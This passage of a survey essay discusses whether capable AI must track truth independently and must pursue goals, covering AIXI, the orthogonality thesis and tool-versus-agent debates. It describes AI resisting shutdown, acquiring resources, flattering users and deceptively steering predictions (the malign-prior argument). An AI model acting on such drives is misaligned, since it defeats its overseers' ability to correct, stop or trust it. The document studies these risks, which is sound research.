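# Must a highly capable AI work out the truth for itself, and must it pursue goals?

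## The two claims, and what capability, truth-tracking and agency mean

Researchers and philosophers who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often make two claims. The truth claim holds that a system with enough knowledge and ability must be able to tell what is true without relying on what people say. The agency claim holds that ability alone will lead such a system to start pursuing goals in the world. Neither claim implies the other. A system could work out facts that no human knows and do nothing with them, and another could pursue a goal relentlessly while acting on false beliefs. The truth claim bears on whether people could ever hand over questions that they cannot settle themselves, and the agency claim on whether a machine able to settle such questions would also have goals of its own.

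### Four strengths of each claim

People make both claims at four different strengths, and evidence against one strength can leave the others standing.

Some people make the two claims true by definition. If being "superintelligent" includes being free of one's teachers' mistakes, then a superintelligent system tracks the truth whatever its teachers believe. If "intelligent" means good at achieving goals, then an intelligent system has goals. No experiment can refute a claim that is true by definition, but applying it to a particular machine requires first showing that the machine fits the definition.

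Others hold that high performance requires the property. They argue that a system that only repeats what people say must fail at hard tasks, because people are sometimes wrong and often haven't addressed the question. Similarly, a system without goals must fail at long tasks, because it won't keep an aim in view and work around obstacles. A single highly capable system that lacked the property would refute this claim, though how far would depend on the tasks it could do. A counterexample in chess would be little evidence about whether running a laboratory requires the property.

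A more cautious version is that training is likely to produce the property, whether or not performance requires it. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, disputed the view that a system which learns to predict human text can never surpass human performance. If he is right, a system trained by imitation can surpass its sources, but this would not show that training usually makes a system independent of them.

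The last version is that developers may simply choose to build systems with the property. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that economic and military competition is already selecting for more agentic and autonomous systems. They could be right even if a system without goals would perform just as well. The commercial pressure is less clear for the truth claim, since customers pay for agreeable answers as well as correct ones.

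The words "through its ability alone" in the agency claim fit only the first two versions. Someone who says that companies will build agents because they want them is not claiming that ability alone makes an AI an agent, though the practical result may be the same.

### Capability and truth-tracking

Capability means how well a system performs over a range of tasks, regardless of whether it does so by copying, calculating or pursuing a goal.

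A system tracks the truth on some matter when its answers would change if the facts were different, so its correct answers are not luck. A stopped clock is right twice a day but fails this test, because it would show the same time at any hour. The test is counterfactual, so one correct answer cannot establish truth-tracking. The tester has to vary the fact, or find cases where it varies naturally, and check whether the answer changes to match.

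A system can pass this test and still depend entirely on people. For example, a program that looks up populations in an almanac tracks the truth through the almanac. If a town had grown faster, the almanac would list a larger number and the program would report it. But if the town grows and the printer leaves the old figure in place, the program will be wrong too. Independent truth-tracking is truth-tracking that holds even where the system's human sources or trainers are wrong. Testing for it means varying the facts and the sources separately.

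In *The Scientist AI*, a paper from the research organisation LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues ask what would happen if someone flooded the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on that text in the ordinary way, with no later correction, would come to assert that the Earth is flat because its sources had changed, even though the Earth's shape had not.

Independence requires some route to the fact other than simply repeating a human verdict. That route can be measurement, calculation, or an inference that takes into account who said what and why they might have said it. A system can therefore learn from human writing and still be independent. Text contains measurements, eyewitness reports and arguments, and a careful reader can sometimes infer from them something that none of the writers believed, as a detective can learn from a set of false alibis.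 Like truth-tracking itself, independence varies by subject and by degree, so a system might be independent in arithmetic but rely entirely on human verdicts in history.

### Agency

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and divide it into three parts: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. They developed this account for a research programme that aims to build a capable predictor that has no goals, but the account is useful whether or not the programme succeeds.

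Affordances are the actions open to a system. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast a scale, which can only display a weight, with a language model that has internet access and can send emails, query databases and execute code. Answering a question is also an affordance. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a program on an isolated computer can still affect the world through its operators.

Goal-directedness means favouring some outcomes over others and adjusting behaviour to bring them about despite obstacles. Both papers describe the first half of this definition in terms of symmetry, saying that a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, has no preference if its training rewards it only for matching the observed data, but it acquires one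 if the developer counts one class twice as heavily. The second half of the definition is needed because such a classifier favours a label but does nothing to get round obstacles.

The remaining part, intelligence, is the ability to acquire and use knowledge through learning, memory and reasoning. If intelligence is a component of agency, then a more intelligent system is by definition more agentic, even if its goals and affordances are unchanged. The agency claim is interesting only if it means that growing intelligence also makes a system more goal-directed. Affordances are a partly separate matter because people usually grant them, for example by connecting a model to an email account.

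### Definitions of intelligence that already contain goals

Under some well-known definitions the agency claim is true before anyone looks at a machine. The most influential comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

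π is the agent, which can be any rule that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next action. Each μ is an environment that sends back observations and rewards, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in a given environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can compute K exactly, so tests can only approximate the measure. It still ranks agents sensibly. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low because it earns reward in chess and almost nowhere else.

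In Legg and Hutter's framework, even a system that only makes forecasts can count as an agent with a goal. One of their illustrations is the Two Coins Game, in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. Every highly intelligent system pursues goals in this sense, because the formula adds up reward. But the formula does not settle whether the same forecaster would tamper with the coins if it could.

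Legg and Hutter knew that tying intelligence to goals was a choice. They allow that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without any objective, but they set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This argument is weaker for a system that answers questions, because its answers can reveal what it knows even though the purpose belongs to the person asking. One could count answering well as the system's goal, but then the link between intelligence and goals again follows from the definition.

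Other definitions of intelligence leave open whether it requires goals. Legg and Hutter's survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), includes several that mention goals and at least one that does not, which defines intelligence as the ability to process information properly in a complex environment. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six candidates, including the maximisation of reward and the ability to predict. He finds prediction the strongest but objects that it does not explain how predictions are linked to behaviour, so he adds a capacity to benefit from one's predictions, which brings back something close to a goal. Chen also borrows a caution from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a proposed definition of an inexact concept is more or less satisfactory, never simply right or wrong. If he is right, we cannot learn how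 a future machine will behave by choosing among the six definitions.

Like Legg and Hutter's definition, definitions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, tend to include agency. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) reviews five of them and finds two recurring requirements, generality and agency. One of the five also requires the system to identify and refine its goals without human help. Calderonio then imagines an automated car factory that starts when a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots improvise a substitute that was not in the blueprint. He nevertheless denies that the robots decided anything, because a human started them and supplied the purpose. By that standard, the agency claim is false of any machine that needs a start button, however capable it is. The origin of the goal matters less on the graded account,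 which counts the factory's behaviour as goal-directed because it worked around an obstacle towards a finished car.

### Truth-tracking and agency in four systems

Because both properties come in degrees, the cells below compare systems with one another and mark no sharp boundary.

| | Little agency | More agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracks the truth well in its field** | A weather model: different pressure readings would give a different forecast, and no outcome is preferred | A competent coding agent: it edits a program, runs the tests and revises its work when they fail |
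| **Tracks little or nothing** | A thermostat: it registers one temperature, and a lamp beside the sensor will fool it | A chatbot that flatters: it praises a business plan, sound or not, and adapts its praise to the user's reactions |

The thermostat holds a room at a set temperature against draughts and open doors, so it is goal-directed in a primitive way. It is on the left only because it has one switch and almost no knowledge. The chatbot's placement is also debatable. It may have something like a goal of winning approval, or only a habit left over from training, and its behaviour in conversation could look the same either way. The four systems show that a system of modest ability can have one property without the other. They cannot refute a claim about much more capable systems, in which the empty combinations might be impossible or merely rare.

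### How developers train these systems

Several arguments about both claims depend on how a system learned what it knows. A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, starts with pretraining on a vast body of text. The model predicts the next word or word fragment, and the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the one that actually came next. The model succeeds by predicting what people wrote, including popular falsehoods.

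Training on human ratings usually comes next. People grade or compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. This makes the model far more useful. But raters cannot penalise an error they don't notice, and they may reward one that pleases them.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses results instead of a rater's opinion. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, a check scores the outcome, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a rewarded result. If the check is sound, this can correct errors that come from human sources. It also selects behaviour for its effects, which is why the method is so prominent in arguments about goals.

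A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns, for example by feeding error messages back to a coding model and prompting it to try again. It involves no training. Fornasiere and colleagues observe that scaffolding can make even a plain text predictor goal-directed. The scaffold supplies a goal, and because people are agents, the model acts like one when it continues the text as a person with that goal might.

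### Bayes' rule and calibration

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The prior, P(H), is the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E arrives, and the posterior, P(H | E), is its probability afterwards. Suppose a player of the Two Coins Game gives a 10% chance to both coins being loaded to land heads nine times in ten, and a 90% chance to both being fair. The player tosses both coins and gets two heads. Loaded coins do this 81% of the time and fair coins 25%, so the posterior for loaded coins is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.225), or about 26%. If the player tosses both coins twice more and gets two heads each time, it rises to about 79%.

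The rule's conclusions depend on the quality of the evidence and the prior it is given. A player who hears about the same toss from three friends and counts it as three tosses will become more confident than the evidence justifies, and a system that reads a thousand copies of one mistaken report can make the same error. People can also disagree about the prior. Legg and Hutter's weights amount to a prior in favour of simple worlds, an application of Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of the razor. Such disagreements tend to fade when there is plenty of evidence, but the prior can decide the answer when there is little.

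A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events occur, so that about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out true. Bengio and colleagues illustrate poor calibration with a football pundit who understates his confidence to protect his reputation and a novice who thinks the team with the star player is bound to win. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can have it without tracking the truth. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though the forecast stays the same when a storm is approaching.

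### An alloy and a minimum wage

Two questions will serve as test cases. Does a given alloy crack at minus 40 degrees? And does a higher minimum wage reduce employment?

The alloy question is checkable, meaning that someone can test the answer by proof, by running code, by experiment or by waiting for the event. Once an engineer has specified the load and the shape of the sample, they can cool the metal, apply the load and see what happens. The counterfactual test is also easy to apply, because the engineer can substitute a different alloy and see whether the system's answer changes with the result.

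The wage question is contested, meaning that informed people disagree on it because evidence, concepts or values leave room for disagreement. It does not specify whose employment, over what period, or whether a cut in hours counts. Economists have a large body of evidence on it, but they cannot observe the same economy both with and without the increase. A system that had worked out the effect for itself might give the same answer, in the same words, as one that had absorbed the prevailing opinion of its sources, and no quick experiment would distinguish the two.

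## 2000 to 2014: oracles, tools, and the separation of beliefs from goals

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an early researcher in machine learning, described a way to predict any sequence of symbols by considering every computer program that could have produced it. The method has no reward and does not rank outcomes as better or worse. In 2000 Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* added a reward, which gave the method a goal and turned it into an ideal agent now known as AIXI.

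Solomonoff induction starts from a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program. Given the data so far, x, it takes every program whose output begins with x, weights each one by 2 to the power of minus its length, and adds up the weights:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the star means the output may continue after x. This function is the universal prior. A program that gets a symbol wrong no longer counts. The predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

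Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) presents Solomonoff's proof that these predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. The expected squared errors, added up over all time, total at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of that process, plus a constant. If the process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 350, plus the constant.

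This method doesn't rely on human verdicts, but it is guaranteed only to predict the next item in its data, which may not amount to working out the truth for itself. With enough readings from an engineer's test rig, it would learn whether an alloy cracks at minus 40 degrees. If its data were economists' articles on the minimum wage, it would learn to predict what economists write, whether or not they are right.

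AIXI acts as well as predicts. In each cycle it takes an action a and receives a percept x, which includes a reward r. The programs now stand for possible environments that respond to actions. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final cycle m:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(x_k\ldots x_m \mid \text{history},\,a_k\ldots a_m)$$

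The factor ξ is the predictor, and the rewards in brackets are the goal. The maxima represent the assumption that AIXI will take the best action at every later step, and the sums average over what might happen in between.

Suppose a machine has a lever and a bell, and a predictor assigns weight to only three programs. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the bell rings only if someone pulls the lever. In the second, 11 bits long, it always rings. In the third, 12 bits long, it rings only if nobody pulls the lever. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Two agents share this predictor and have one move each, but one earns a point if the bell rings and the other if it stays silent.

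| Action | Chance that the bell rings | Expected reward if ringing pays | Expected reward if silence pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 6/7 | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| Leave it alone | 3/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 |

The two agents agree about every fact, but only the first pulls the lever. If we delete both reward columns, we still have the predictions but no basis for choosing an action.

The rewards do affect what each agent learns next, because each sees only the result of its own action. A pure predictor cannot choose its data. This is why *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes Solomonoff's theory as a universal solution to all *passive* prediction problems. The paper also notes that the theory is incomputable.

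The mathematics therefore proves that ideal prediction does not logically require goals. But no computer can run the ideal predictor, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no computable predictor can be universal. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that calculates the probability the predictor gives each possible next symbol, then outputs a symbol whose probability is at most one half. Repeating this at every step produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

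Approximation doesn't remove the problem. As Sterkenburg points out, someone has to decide when to stop calculating and issue a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor with blind spots. Hutter designed a version of AIXI that limits the running time t and the length l of its programs, but its computing time grows as t · 2^l. For programs of 300 bits, 2^l exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

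A real predictor must therefore choose which hypotheses to examine and which calculations to skip. The theorem does not show whether choosing well requires anything like a goal.

The choice of universal machine is another problem for the truth claim. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, but Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between the probabilities they assign to the same sequence can be anything. Two ideal predictors using different universal machines could therefore disagree when given the same limited evidence about the minimum wage.

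### Agents inside the universal prior

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this predictor, which has no goals, might give answers that serve someone else's goals. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates the argument step by step. The universal prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time, so a short program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years can carry a lot of weight. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. He estimates that the observations surrounding an important real decision contain far more, about a million bytes.

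The inhabitants of such a universe might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make decisions. They could simulate those people's world and make their own universe's output match it, changing the output only when a false prediction would bring about something they want. Until then, their program would predict as well as one that always matched that world, so nobody could tell the two apart from past data, however much they had.

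One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu answers that the cheating needs no extra code, because the simulated inhabitants themselves decide to cheat. The convergence theorem doesn't rule out such cheating either. It limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so a few false predictions at decisive moments could fit within the limit.

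It is less clear that the inhabitants could control the output at all. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, an online exchange with Christiano, a critic argues that nothing inside the simulated universe reveals which of its features the program prints. Even a small machine might have 80 output instructions with three options each, which leaves the inhabitants guessing among 3^80 possibilities. Christiano replies that they don't need to know, because they can write their message in many conspicuous places at once, such as the most energetic events in their universe. The honest program also needs a complicated output rule, since it must pick out one camera on Earth.

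*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly accepts Christiano's view, which its author had previously doubted. Although any real predictor is part of the world, Solomonoff induction treats the predictor as standing outside it, and so gives no special weight to hypotheses in which the data reach a computer that makes predictions. This omission gives some advantage to the hypothesis of a universe of interfering simulators, because they would simulate only places where someone makes decisions. The author lists many obstacles, including that the simulators' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early, and contain enormous computing power. The author guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

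The argument rests on rough estimates of weights that no one can compute. Even if the argument succeeds, the predictor itself has no goal. The danger is that it can pass on the goals of agents it models, and this can happen without any simulated universes whenever the data come from people who want something.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

The separation of prediction from reward in AIXI resembles an older distinction between belief and desire. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A thirsty man can use reason to find the well, but he walks to it because he wants water. Elizabeth Anscombe later illustrated a similar contrast in *Intention* (1957) with a shopper who carries a list and a detective who writes down what the shopper buys. If the record doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the record,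 but if the list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's record, and desires are like the shopper's list.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this kind of separation to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. One caveat is that a very simple system may be unable to represent a very complicated goal.

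AIXI supports the thesis in theory, because you can write any reward into its formula without changing the predictor. *Arguing orthogonality published form* makes this argument, then defends a narrower version of the thesis for physically possible machines. It argues that if people can build AI with human-level ability, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent system can have, and it leaves open whether such a system must have any. People sometimes take it to mean that a sufficiently intelligent system will have some goal, probably a strange one. That doesn't follow, just as the fact that any colour of paint can go on any size of house doesn't mean that every large house is painted. The thesis therefore cannot support the agency claim.

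The orthogonality thesis is also about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. A particular training method might produce helpful systems far more often than systems that want to count grains of sand. Showing that training usually produces sensible goals therefore wouldn't refute the thesis.

Some moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinions, object more directly. Suppose that nobody can fully grasp that an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. A system that knew everything would know the moral facts, and this knowledge would give it motives. If this is right, the truth claim leads to a version of the agency claim, and some combinations of great intelligence and terrible goals are impossible.

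One answer is to deny that moral knowledge motivates. People seem able to recognise that an act is wrong and not care, and philosophers who accept these cases as genuine conclude that motivation must come from something else. The realist can reply that such people don't really understand that the act is wrong, and only know that others call it wrong.

Bostrom's answer doesn't require settling that dispute. He considers Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on Tuesday over mild discomfort on Monday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom points out that even if it is, someone who has it could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all that Bostrom means by intelligence in the orthogonality thesis. Similarly, even if moral beliefs provide some motivation, a stronger desire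 could outweigh it.

The argument therefore depends on what "full knowledge" includes. If it includes only what a system needs to predict and plan, the system could forecast every moral judgement people will ever make without being motivated by any of them. The realist may be right if full knowledge also includes whatever makes a moral truth motivating, but high capability alone wouldn't show that a machine has such knowledge.

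### Drives that presuppose a goal

Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is one of the main sources for the idea that advanced AI will seek power. Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself and keep its goal unchanged, unless its designers specifically counteract these tendencies. He suggested that even a chess-playing robot might resist being switched off, because it could not win games while it was off.

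The two agents with the lever and the bell show why opposite goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose each has learned to get its point every round, 50 rounds remain, and an off switch would end the game. Each agent would lose 50 points if it were switched off, so both have a reason to prevent it, although one's goal is noise and the other's is silence. The predictor they share earns no points, so it has no such reason.

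Bostrom generalised this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those goals help achieve many different ends.

Both arguments start from a system that already has a goal. Omohundro defined an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. The drives he described are therefore not evidence that a system without goals would acquire one as it became more capable. But they make the agency claim more important, because if greater capability did bring a goal, even one that looked harmless, dangerous intermediate goals could follow.

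### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on tools

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. He objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but only displays them and doesn't take control of the car.

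Karnofsky described agents and tools as two-step procedures that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it in a form people can understand, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. He thought a highly capable AI could work as a tool, and that people could use it to examine the risks of building an agent before they built one.

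Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the following month that the comparison with Google Maps hides most of the difficulty. A driver knows what makes a route good and can read the whole route on a screen. A plan for curing a disease might have millions of consequences, too many for anyone to read. The tool would have to select the ones that matter to people, which requires a good model of what people care about. Specifying what people care about is also a central problem in building a safe agent, so the tool design does not avoid it.

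Yudkowsky's objection is a strong argument against the view that tools are automatically safe. It supports the agency claim much less, because a planner won't carry out a plan just because people can't check it. A programmer could turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent by replacing the instruction to display the plan with one to execute it, but someone has to make that change. Whether market pressure would lead people to make it became a central question after 2015.

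### Bostrom on oracles and tools

Bostrom took up both designs in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined an oracle as a system that only answers questions. He thought limiting a system to answers would make it easier to contain, and he discussed further precautions, such as allowing only yes or no answers and comparing answers from several oracles built in different ways. But he warned that an oracle whose goal is to answer accurately might try to acquire more computing power to do so. This is Omohundro's argument again, and it applies only if the designers built the oracle as an agent with accuracy as its goal. Solomonoff's predictor has no such goal, and it would not replace a hard question with an easier one even if it could.

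His argument about tools is more troubling because it doesn't assume a goal of that kind. Ordinary software is safe partly because programmers work out the solution themselves and the program follows it. A powerful tool would instead search a vast number of possible solutions and return the one that scored best on some formal criterion. If a hospital asked for the plan that would shorten its waiting list the most, the top-scoring plan might be to remove every patient from the list. People who trusted and followed that plan would do harm, even though the search has no wish to harm anyone or to act at all.

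The tool's answer in this example is also true, since the plan would shorten the list more than any other. Answering a badly chosen question correctly does not protect users, and a better search is more likely to find solutions they never thought to rule out.

Bostrom gave a real example of an unexpected solution. Researchers had used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to produce a circuit that generates a regular oscillating signal. The winning circuit lacked a component that seemed essential. It turned out to work as a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers and amplify them. The search selected this circuit because it produced the required oscillation, although neither the search nor the circuit had any desire to listen to the computers.

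He saw a second danger in the search process itself. A sophisticated search might plan its own work by deciding which data to gather and how to use its computing power. If it could also affect the outside world, the best plan for completing the search might include getting more computers or preventing an interruption. The need to make good use of limited resources, which the incomputable ideal never faces, could therefore make the search behave much like an agent.

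This comes closer to supporting the agency claim than anything in the orthogonality thesis or Omohundro's drives, but it is still conditional. A search can allocate its own computing time without considering actions outside the computer, and whether it considers them depends on what its designers let it model and control. Bostrom concluded that it may be better to build an agent deliberately, with a structure people can inspect, than to let agent-like behaviour emerge haphazardly from a powerful search. The designers of non-agentic systems in 2025 and 2026 drew the opposite conclusion and tried to keep goals out of the predictor.

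## 2015 to 2021: arguments that useful systems become agents

### People as the slowest step

Karnofsky had pointed out that a programmer can choose whether a system displays its plan or executes it. In 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would lead developers to choose agents, because agents get more done and learn better.

The claim that agents get more done relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a person's work takes up a share h of the total time, and the machine becomes k times faster at the rest. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

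$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

If a trader has to approve each order and this takes half of the total time, making the machine that does the rest 10 times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster. Making it 1,000 times faster still doesn't quite double the speed. Improving the machine further would then barely help, so the firm would gain far more speed by removing the trader.

People who work with an AI can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by misclicking.

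The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* as a long reply to the idea that advanced AI must consist of agents. He accepted that people gain by handing split-second decisions to AI in markets and on battlefields. But he argued that for strategic decisions, the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate the advice they get. A government that takes months to decide on a minimum wage loses little if an official spends a week reading the analysis.

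Cheaper computing has since strengthened Gwern's argument. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate that if recent trends continue, the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. Suppose a job now takes $100 of computing and $50 of a person's time. After three years the computing would cost about $1.56, and the person's share of the total cost would have risen from a third to 97%. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too. They warn that more advanced systems may need much more computing, so actual costs may fall more slowly.

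*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, says AI laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. *AGI isn't just a technology* endorses Gwern's argument and concludes that agency "seems inevitable". In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) thinks people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic systems, but finds it "not at all obvious" that a sufficiently capable system must be an agent. The economic evidence supports only the prediction that people will build agents, because it concerns what firms want to build.

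### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's argument about learning has a stronger conclusion, that a system able to act will also end up more intelligent. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature below which an alloy always cracks, and knows that it lies between 0 and minus 128. Fixing the list of tests in advance would require 127 samples, one for each degree in between. If the engineer instead chooses each test after seeing the last result, starting at minus 64 and halving the remaining range each time, 7 samples are enough. Gwern cites a general result of this kind for a simple learning problem, in which choosing the examples cuts the number needed for an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

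Gwern finds similar advantages throughout machine learning. A neural network can select which parts of an image to examine, how long to compute and which examples to train on. It can also try things that the people it learned from never did. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in records of human games, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system trained only on records of their behaviour gets few examples of the situations that follow such mistakes.

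This connects the agency claim to the truth claim. Where human sources are wrong about a question or don't cover it, new observations may be the only way to find the answer, and a system that makes its own observations can choose the most informative ones.

The essay also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can do. The proof doesn't show that every excellent system must be an agent, because it sets no limit on how good a tool can be.

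The argument also depends on what counts as an action. Gwern includes choosing which part of an image to process, which is far from having a goal in the world. Halving a temperature range takes only a few lines of code, and a program that did it would stop if the freezer broke. The argument is strongest for skills that a system can learn only by trying. Gwern points out that a set of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system would have to test its best attempt, improve it and test again. Even then, the resulting skill might serve no purpose beyond gripping objects.

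### Drexler's services

Drexler described how an economy could have very capable AI without relying on general-purpose agents. In his model, comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems has broad ability together, but each system does a bounded task. Some translate text or design aircraft, and others develop new services when people want them. A translation system could benefit from superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics, but its job would still end when it had produced the translation.

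He also separated learning from acting, which answers part of Gwern's argument about intelligence. Self-driving cars can send their experience to a central system that learns from millions of miles of driving each day. That system doesn't control the cars, which can each run a fixed program that doesn't learn while driving. Someone still has to decide which experiences would be informative, but an engineer or a separate program can do that, perhaps more slowly.

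Systems that give advice are harder to keep within bounds. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that must find the best plan using its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. The owner could refuse, but refusing would be difficult if the tool were also good at getting its advice accepted. Drexler proposes judging each option by what would happen if somebody took it, because judging the advice by what actually happens afterwards would reward the system for persuading people. He admits that competition may still favour systems with appealing messages.

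Drexler also made larger concessions. He thought people would probably build general-purpose agents unless someone prevented it, and that a group of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents.

Since 2019, developers have increasingly used a single general model for many tasks that Drexler would give to specialised systems. A general model can also do bounded jobs one at a time, so this doesn't refute his account. But, as Tarsney notes, a scaffold can turn such a model into part of an agent. Drexler's account gives a reason to doubt that high performance requires agents, but nobody has yet tested it by building the full range of services without agents.

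### The money pump and expected utility

Another argument for the agency claim starts from the cost of inconsistent preferences. Suppose a trading program prefers tin to copper, zinc to tin, and copper to zinc, and will pay £1 to swap a metal for one it prefers. Starting with a tonne of copper, it pays £1 to swap the copper for tin, £1 to swap the tin for zinc, and £1 to swap the zinc for copper. It then has the same copper and £3 less, and after 100 rounds it has lost £300. Philosophers call this a money pump.

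No scale of value could represent these preferences, because copper would have to score higher than itself. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly when such a scale exists. Their theorem is about lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability, and it requires an agent's preferences to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
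- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of the two.

An agent meets all four if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome x a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

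$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

If copper has a utility of 0, tin 6 and zinc 10, the agent would trade its tin for a 70% chance of zinc and a 30% chance of copper, because that gamble has an expected utility of 7. It would refuse the same gamble at even odds, because the expected utility would be only 5.

Writers on AI risk combined the theorem with the money pump. They argued that a highly capable system would not waste what it values, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore behave like an agent pursuing goals.

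### Whether coherence implies goals

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that maximising expected utility doesn't imply having goals in any interesting sense, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021) illustrates this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its twitching is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the creature twitches exactly as it actually does, and 0 to every other history.

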